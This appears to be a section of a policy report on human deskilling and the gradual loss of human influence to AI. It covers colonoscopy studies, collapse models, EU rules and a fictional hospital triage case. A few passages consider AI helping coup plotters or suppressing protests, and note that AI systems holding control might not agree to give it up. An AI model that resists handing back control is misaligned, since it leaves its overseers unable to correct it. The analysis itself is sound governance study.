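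### Do doctors lose their skills when they use AI?

Whether people could take work back from AI depends partly on whether they still know how to do it. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without the software.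 That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 105).

The doctors may not have lost any skill. This was an observational study, so the two groups of patients could have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The centres also performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection fell most at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

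Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than before they had it. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that something else had changed, unless the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)). *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

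The Polish study could not show whether the doctors' detection rates would recover, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this by taking the software away, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the period when they used it. The researchers measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

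| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may occur while doctors are using AI and disappear after they stop.

This is better evidence about recovery than the Polish study, but it does not rule out lasting harm. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The software did not help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed.

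AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. None of these studies can show what would happen if a whole generation of doctors relied on the software throughout their careers.

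### How could skills or knowledge collapse?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to explain how a gradual improvement in AI might cause a sudden loss of human skill. Skill, H, runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at this rate:

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the last minus sign represents learning, and the rest represents forgetting. α and β determine how fast each happens. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they need some skill to learn quickly. ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin learning slowly. In a separate equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

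These assumptions create a feedback loop. People who practise less lose skill, which makes AI more attractive by comparison, so they delegate even more. Park and colleagues measure AI's capability on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert. In their simulations, people keep more than 80 percent of full skill if AI's capability is below 0.8, 59 percent if it is 0.85, and 16 percent if it is 0.9. Skill falls most steeply near 0.85, and this point stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when the researchers vary their assumptions.

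Recovery is slow because relearning depends on the skill people still have. According to the equation, someone with half of full skill who stops using AI relearns about 13 times as fast as someone with 1 percent. But people with little skill might learn faster from a good teacher, colleagues abroad or AI itself. When Park and colleagues raised ε, which represents learning that doesn't depend on existing skill, from 0.01 to 0.25, the recovery time fell from 77.8 to 28 units.

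How people use AI may also matter. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than a comparison group on later exams without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did no worse than that group.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They chose the rate of forgetting in medicine to match the Polish result, so that result cannot also confirm the model. If busier clinics caused some of the decline, their rate is too high. By their measure, which compares AI's test scores with those of human experts, GPT-4 had roughly reached the threshold by March 2023 and later models were above it. Test scores may overstate how well AI does real work. But if AI keeps improving and heavy users' skills fall only gradually, that would be evidence against a sudden threshold.

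In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model the loss of shared knowledge. They assume that good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and that people often acquire both at once. For example, a loan officer who looks into the accounts of Joan's plumbing business learns whether Joan can repay, and also something about plumbing businesses that could help other loan officers.

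If AI gives the officer accurate advice about each applicant, she can make good decisions with less investigation. She has little reason to consider what her colleagues would have learned from her work. The bank's decisions may improve at first, but over time its officers add less to their shared knowledge. In the model, if AI's advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort enough in response, shared knowledge eventually disappears. When the advice is somewhat less accurate, there can be two stable outcomes. A community keeps its shared knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it.

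The collapse depends on people greatly reducing their effort when they get better advice, and on general knowledge being at least partly a by-product of work on individual cases. A bank could make general knowledge less dependent on individual cases by paying a few people to study plumbing businesses full time. Acemoglu and colleagues find that sharing general knowledge more effectively always makes collapse less likely. Deliberately making AI's advice less precise can also prevent collapse, although some decisions would be worse in the meantime. If AI could generate new general knowledge itself, some general knowledge would survive even without human effort.

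Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that people became less active on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, because they turned to AI. This fits the model, but the number of posts is a poor measure of knowledge because many of the questions people stopped posting may have had well-known answers.

### What could preserve people's influence?

People who lose a skill may still control how the work is done. Most patients cannot read a mammogram, but they can change doctors, sue a negligent one or vote for stricter rules. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegating work to AI does not in itself show that people have permanently lost power, because they may still have the right to decide, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. A loss of influence is permanent only if people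 have no realistic way to reverse it. Even RAND's terminal state, in which one coalition decides everything, need not last if others can still change the rules.

Voters could regain influence by electing a government that limits AI or shares out its profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections might continue but matter less. Politicians could come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and a state that does not need its citizens' work would lose less by ignoring them. That does not explain why politicians who could lose the next election would ignore voters. The argument is stronger if AI also helps governments suppress protests or influence what voters believe, both of which Kulveit and colleagues consider possible.

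People without wages could also live on income from shares in AI companies, if they owned any. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people well off, but expect them to have less influence over economic decisions. If property rights held, shares would still protect their owners better than state payments would, because a government can cut a payment in its next budget.

Competition protects people better from a coup than from gradual disempowerment. If several companies offer equally capable AI, a small group will find it harder to keep the best systems for itself. An army that buys robots from several suppliers is also less exposed to secret loyalties that any one supplier might build in. But competition can speed up gradual disempowerment, because a bank that employs loan officers may lose customers to a cheaper rival that uses AI instead.

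The law could reserve some decisions for people and require AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. But it expects some to last because no one person can remove them, and it thinks leaders may never attempt a coup if they see no clear opportunity.

Both dangers would remain even if AI reliably did what its users wanted. Every bank's system could follow its instructions perfectly while the banks together stopped needing staff. In a coup, AI would be dangerous because it obeyed the plotters. Reliable AI would protect people better if it worked for them as well as for institutions. An assistant could warn a voter about a proposed law and help her organise opposition to it, though the government might have a more capable assistant.

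Any one of these protections might let people restore the others, so anyone who argues that the loss would be permanent has to explain why all of them would fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same incentives to replace people affect companies, states and culture at once. This is a plausible reason to expect people to lose influence in all three, but it does not show that they would lose all of it.

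### How could a hospital, a bank or a ministry tell?

An institution can observe that people have not regained lost influence so far, but it cannot observe that the loss is permanent. It can still test whether they have a realistic way to regain that influence. The evidence for irreversible loss becomes stronger if people fail to regain it despite having time, money and outside help.

A hospital could repeat the Norwegian trial with more doctors and a longer period of AI use. It would measure how often the doctors find adenomas without AI, let them use the software for two years, then remove it and retrain them for six months. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 percent, it would need about 800 colonoscopies in each period, or more if results varied widely between doctors. A second doctor could review the recordings with the software's help so that the test did not harm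 patients.

If these doctors' detection rate fell to 22 percent and then returned to 28, the loss was reversible. If it stayed at 22, they may have suffered lasting harm, but the hospital could still hire other doctors. Irreversible loss would be much more plausible if detection rates stayed low at every hospital and nobody could train new doctors to do better.

A bank could give its loan officers 500 old loan applications and see how well they predict, without AI, which borrowers repaid. It should also test whether people can still change its lending policy. For instance, its board could decide to lend more to self-employed people and check three months later whether the bank had done so. If it had, the board would still control lending policy, even if none of its members understood every detail of the AI model.

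Repeated failed attempts by both the board and the regulator to change the policy would be evidence of irreversible loss, provided that neither the supplier nor a competitor could help and Joan could not borrow from a lender with a different policy. The bank might be able to change its policy but refuse because the current one is profitable, so the regulator would need to order the change and see whether the bank could carry it out.

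The most important test for a ministry is whether an election can still change what it does. After parliament amends a benefit rule, auditors could measure how long payments take to change and check whether officials can explain the new amounts. They could also have staff process some claims without AI, to find out whether the ministry could still do the work if a supplier withdrew its model. The Dutch tax authority stopped using its risk model and Australia ended Robodebt, so both states could still correct themselves, though only after years of harm.

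If successive governments with clear majorities tried to replace a ministry's AI system and failed, that would be evidence of an irreversible loss of influence. The evidence would be stronger if officials could not run the service by hand, no other supplier could take over, and the ministry could not carry out court orders. Governments also fail at reform for ordinary reasons, such as cost and disagreements within a coalition, so auditors should compare the ministry with similar ones that use little AI. If those ministries carry out comparable reforms in a year while the one that relies on AI takes three, and the gap grows with each reform, parliament would have a reason to act while it still could.

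## Which responses exist, and would they work?

Legislators have responded to some of these problems, but parts of the main European law do not apply yet and several other responses are only proposals. Each response deals with a different problem. Joan could use a right to an explanation to find out why her bank refused her, but that right would not keep the bank lending if the supplier withdrew its model.

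### Making institutions assess and explain their decisions

Besides human oversight, the EU's AI Act contains two duties that deal with unfair or unexplained decisions. Article 27 requires some institutions to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must write down how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to a regulator, which does not have to approve them.

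When a decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to a clear explanation of its main elements and of the AI system's role in it. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for institutions that use AI, the institution owes this explanation even if a person made the final decision. Both articles exempt systems that help keep electricity, water, gas, heating and road traffic safe.

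The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, changed the timetable.

| Duty or exemption | Date |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Impact assessments, and the rules on which uses are high-risk | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits |
| Systems for those uses first sold before 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
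| Older systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, lists no exception for it. But the right covers only decisions that use a high-risk system, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. The supplier's duty to give the bank the information it needs to explain a decision also starts then. Joan could argue that she already has the right, but her bank could reasonably reply that no system counts as high-risk yet.

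The exemption for older systems covers every copy of the same model. A bank could therefore buy an exempt credit model in 2029 if the supplier first sold it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. This gives suppliers a reason to put off significant design changes, even ones that would make the model fairer.

EU legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and complying without them would have been more expensive. They also made impact assessments easier. An institution can reuse parts of its data-protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. The main objection is that institutions assess themselves, so a bank could fill in the questionnaire quickly and change nothing. The Omnibus makes outside checks easier by letting bodies that enforce equality law obtain an institution's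 documents through the regulator. It also lets institutions use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data would do, but it does not require them to check for bias.

There is no evidence yet of how well these assessments work. An honest assessment in 2013 would probably have shown the Dutch tax authority that its model could harm parents without Dutch citizenship. It might have included little about the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which was not part of the model.

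Public registers of government algorithms already exist. The Dutch one, which includes Amsterdam's Smart Check, has more than a thousand entries. A register costs little, and journalists and citizens can use it to find out what to ask about. But agencies write their own entries, and may describe a model's purpose without giving its error rate.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on software to screen applicants to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Researchers who looked at 391 employers in the law's first months found only 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether they rely on the software enough for the law to apply, so the researchers could not tell which employers without a published audit were breaking it. A register of the software each employer uses would make such a law easier to enforce.

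### Supervising technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and, for important services, a plan for leaving a supplier without interrupting the service. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, and one of the three then oversees each critical supplier.

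The overseer can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can charge it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of $36.5 billion a year, that is up to $1 million a day.

However, the overseer cannot order a supplier to fix a weakness. It makes recommendations, and the supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the service. That threat is weakest against suppliers the banks cannot replace, which are the most important ones to influence under DORA.

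The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks often use AI models through these clouds, so an overseer may see part of the service. But the developer decides how the model behaves and when to replace it. DORA counts indirect reliance on a supplier, so the authorities could add an AI developer later.

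Britain's critical third parties regime began the same month as DORA. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then give the supplier binding directions, a stronger power than the EU's overseers have. But a year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the main AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

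It is too early to tell whether either regime prevents failures. The ECB's count of major incidents that begin at suppliers might show whether they do over several years, though stricter rules can also lead banks to report more incidents. Supervision requires fees and staff time from suppliers. It could also increase concentration if banks treat designation as a mark of quality and give designated suppliers more business.

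Both regimes were built for finance, so they offer little to a hospital or water company that depends on an AI supplier. A European overseer also could not have reversed the American order that took Fable 5 away from foreign users in June 2026. The exit plans that DORA requires would have helped more, if banks had tested them.

### Giving people more ways through

Jain and colleagues define algorithmic pluralism as a state of affairs in which no algorithm or set of algorithms is a severe bottleneck. Lenders could vary their models, their criteria, or the rest of the process, and borrowers could have more lenders to choose from. Jain and colleagues value these changes only as ways to give many different kinds of people opportunities they want, so twelve lenders with different models would not serve that purpose if they all lent to the same people.

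They suggest that regulators collect data on whom employers reject. If employers everywhere keep rejecting applicants with employment gaps, they could let those applicants explain the gaps. Competition authorities could also act when direct competitors share an algorithm. American lawsuits over RealPage, software that landlords share to set rents, offer a precedent.

Joan's lenders could use different models without making more mistakes, because several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Pluralism would reduce accuracy if regulators made a lender give up a clearly better model for the sake of variety. Pluralism is meant to make lenders less consistent with one another, but each lender could still treat identical applicants alike.

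Holding lenders accountable would take more work, because an auditor would have to examine twelve models instead of one. The regulator's data would also need protection. If lenders could see who else had refused Joan, they might all refuse her because the first one did. Hedden and Raghavan argue that when the number of places is fixed, variety among models may only change who misses out.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) suggest adding randomness to decisions where there is only one decision-maker, or where different models keep rejecting the same people. They base their case on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51 percent chance of surviving with it and the other 49 percent. Both have a claim to it. Always giving it to the first patient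 leaves the second with no chance of getting it, because of a difference the model can barely measure. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If the patients' chances were 99 percent and 1 percent, the second patient could still win the kidney. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and randomises only among those near the cut-off.

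One study tested a partial lottery on Swiss data from 2003 about people who had lost their jobs. The aim was to give places on a support programme to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. With 250 places for every 1,000 people, the 125 with the highest predicted risk would get a place, and the next 250 would enter a lottery for the other 125. Without a lottery, about 158 of the 250 places would go to people who did stay unemployed that long, compared with about 110 if every place were assigned at random. The partial lottery would lower the 158 by only one or two, because the predictions are weak near the cut-off.

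A lottery can instead use the disagreement between models. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the data. People whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance depended on how many versions ranked them there. With one type of model, this method randomised 32 percent of the places and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percent. A similar amount of randomising near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 percent.

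Lotteries could also reduce systemic rejection. Suppose four foundations use the same model to award 250 grants each among the same 1,000 businesses. Without lotteries, the same 250 businesses get a grant from every foundation and 750 get nothing. Now suppose each foundation funds the 125 top-ranked businesses and holds its own lottery, like the Swiss one, to award the other 125 grants among the next 250. The 625 lowest-ranked businesses still get nothing, but only about 16 of the 250 in the lotteries lose all four, so the number with no grant falls from 750 to about 641. About eight of those 16 would have been certain of grants without the lotteries. This reduction depends on the draws being separate. If the model's vendor held one draw for all four foundations, 750 businesses would again get nothing.

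With a lottery, two businesses with the same score can get different answers, and the loser cannot learn from the result what to improve. A lottery also weakens accountability if a foundation can blame every refusal on luck or repeat the draw until a friend wins. The foundation could avoid this by publishing each applicant's odds and having an outsider run and record the draw. Applicants could then appeal their odds, but not the result of the draw.

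Schools have used lotteries to admit students, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments. Lotteries suit scarce goods, but not entitlements such as Joan's housing benefit. Jain and colleagues also rule them out in criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant's case on its own. They do not consider the inconsistency of human officials an adequate substitute for a lottery, because prejudice tends to make the bad results fall on the same groups.

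### Keeping collective control

Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those about democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They leave the exact levels to policymakers, and the choice makes a big difference. On the five-person grants committee that decides by majority vote, AI systems could hold two seats if the rule were that every winning majority must include a person, or that people must be able to approve a grant without any AI vote. They could hold none if most of the possible winning majorities had to be entirely human.

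An agency that wants to save money has a reason to choose a weak rule, and so does its supplier. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that America's National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the composition of decision-making groups in its measures of AI risk. That would give auditors a common method, but the institute's AI guidance is voluntary. A parliament is better placed to set the minimum say that people should keep, because that is partly a political question. Independent auditors could then check every year that institutions still meet this minimum.

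Moon and Boudreaux also want institutions to test whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux told RAND that lost control could become irreversible for three reasons: people might lack the skills to take over, removing AI from many connected systems might cost too much, and any AI systems in control would have to agree to give it up. An institution can test the first two by working without AI for a day and estimating the cost of replacing all its AI systems. It can learn little from these tests about whether AI systems would give up control, which is a reason not to give them a deciding vote. The tests also measure only ability, so a ministry may pass them all even if its managers don't intend to let the staff they keep trained take over.

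*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that people affected by AI should help decide its goals, the data it uses and which risks are acceptable, which goes beyond giving citizens a minimum number of seats. This right would let communities influence the system itself, while rights to an explanation or an appeal mostly let one person challenge one result. The paper's proposals include local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage together.

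Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation runs from manipulation at the bottom, through consultation, to citizen control at the top. In a later adaptation, people at the lowest level can do little more than fill in a survey. At the next levels, companies and then governments are in charge, with varying amounts of public input.

Mushkani and colleagues accept that participation can become "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people but give them no power. They also acknowledge that participatory methods for AI are new and hard to use on a large scale, and that medicine and criminal justice may need more technical and legal oversight. Participation also takes time, so a council of volunteers may mostly represent people who have time to spare.

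Citizens need some power that an institution cannot ignore. A citizens' council could have the right to see test results, delay a launch and get a written answer to each recommendation. Choosing members by lot and paying them would make it more representative. An auditor could then count how many recommendations led to changes. If a council has reviewed 20 systems and changed none, the institution probably ignored it, although all 20 systems may have been good. A council can also make mistakes, such as blocking a model that would have helped more poor applicants get loans, so the power to delay a system may be better than a permanent veto.

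### How could a hospital use these responses?

St Anne's, a fictional public hospital in the EU, treats 200 emergency patients a day. Nurses sort them into five levels of urgency when they arrive. In spring 2027 the hospital considers an AI system that would read the nurses' notes and measurements and suggest a level.

The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the system is probably also a medical device. Under the Omnibus, the supplier of such a system follows the approval procedure for medical devices. But because St Anne's is buying an early version, some of the act's duties might not apply until August 2030. The hospital therefore writes these duties into the contract and does its own impact assessment now.

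St Anne's first decides what the system should predict. It asks for a model that predicts who will need life-saving treatment within 24 hours, because one trained to predict which patients get a bed would copy past admission decisions, including bad ones. The contract also requires the supplier to name the underlying model and cloud company, give 60 days' notice of any update, and hand over the hospital's records in a form that other systems can read. A small hospital might not get these terms alone. Ten hospitals buying together might, but they would then all depend on the same supplier.

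For 90 days, the system runs without showing its suggestions to anyone. Of 18,000 patients, 360 turn out to be critically ill. The nurses put 324 of them in the two most urgent levels and miss 36. The system would have moved 900 patients up to those levels, including 26 of the 36. Rechecking each of the 900 for five minutes would take a senior nurse 50 minutes a day and find about two critically ill patients a week.

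St Anne's decides that this is worth it, as long as the system can never lower a patient's urgency level. Nurses record their own level first, and the system can then prompt a recheck of a patient it rates as more urgent. If the system fails, patients are no worse off than before, provided the nurses stay as careful as they were.

The test also shows a possible bias against patients who need an interpreter. Six of the 36 missed patients needed one, and the system found only two of them, compared with 24 of the other 30. Six patients are too few to confirm a bias, but nurses may write less detailed notes when they cannot talk to a patient. The hospital has an interpreter join by phone before the nurse writes the notes, then repeats the test.

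A panel of 12 former patients, chosen by lot and paid, sees these results and can delay the launch by three months. The panel notices that a written explanation would come too late for someone with chest pain. It asks for a rule that any waiting patient can get a second assessment within ten minutes, and the hospital agrees. The nurse in charge of a shift can switch the system off immediately, but only a committee that includes two panel members can switch it back on.

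EU law now requires the hospital to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but does not require it to guarantee any particular level. St Anne's sets its own standard. Twice a year, each nurse sorts 50 old cases without the system's help. In the first year, the nurses recognise 90 percent of the critical cases. If that falls to 82 percent two years later, the hospital will retrain them and have them work without the system for one week a month.

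Every three months, the department also practises a shutdown. For one shift the nurses get no suggestions, while a senior doctor watches the system's alerts in case the nurses miss someone. The hospital measures how long patients wait for a first assessment. Once a year, its technicians also load the exported records into a rival supplier's system to find out whether the hospital could switch.

Some risks remain. The system and the nurses could both miss a new disease that does not resemble anything in the system's training data. The hospital's board could see the nurses' scores fall and still cut their training to pay for the licence. Patients would have little choice, because an ambulance takes them to the nearest hospital. If every hospital in the region buys the same system, one outage will leave them all short of staff on the same night. St Anne's might plan to send some patients to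 its neighbours, but its own drills cannot show whether the neighbours would have room.
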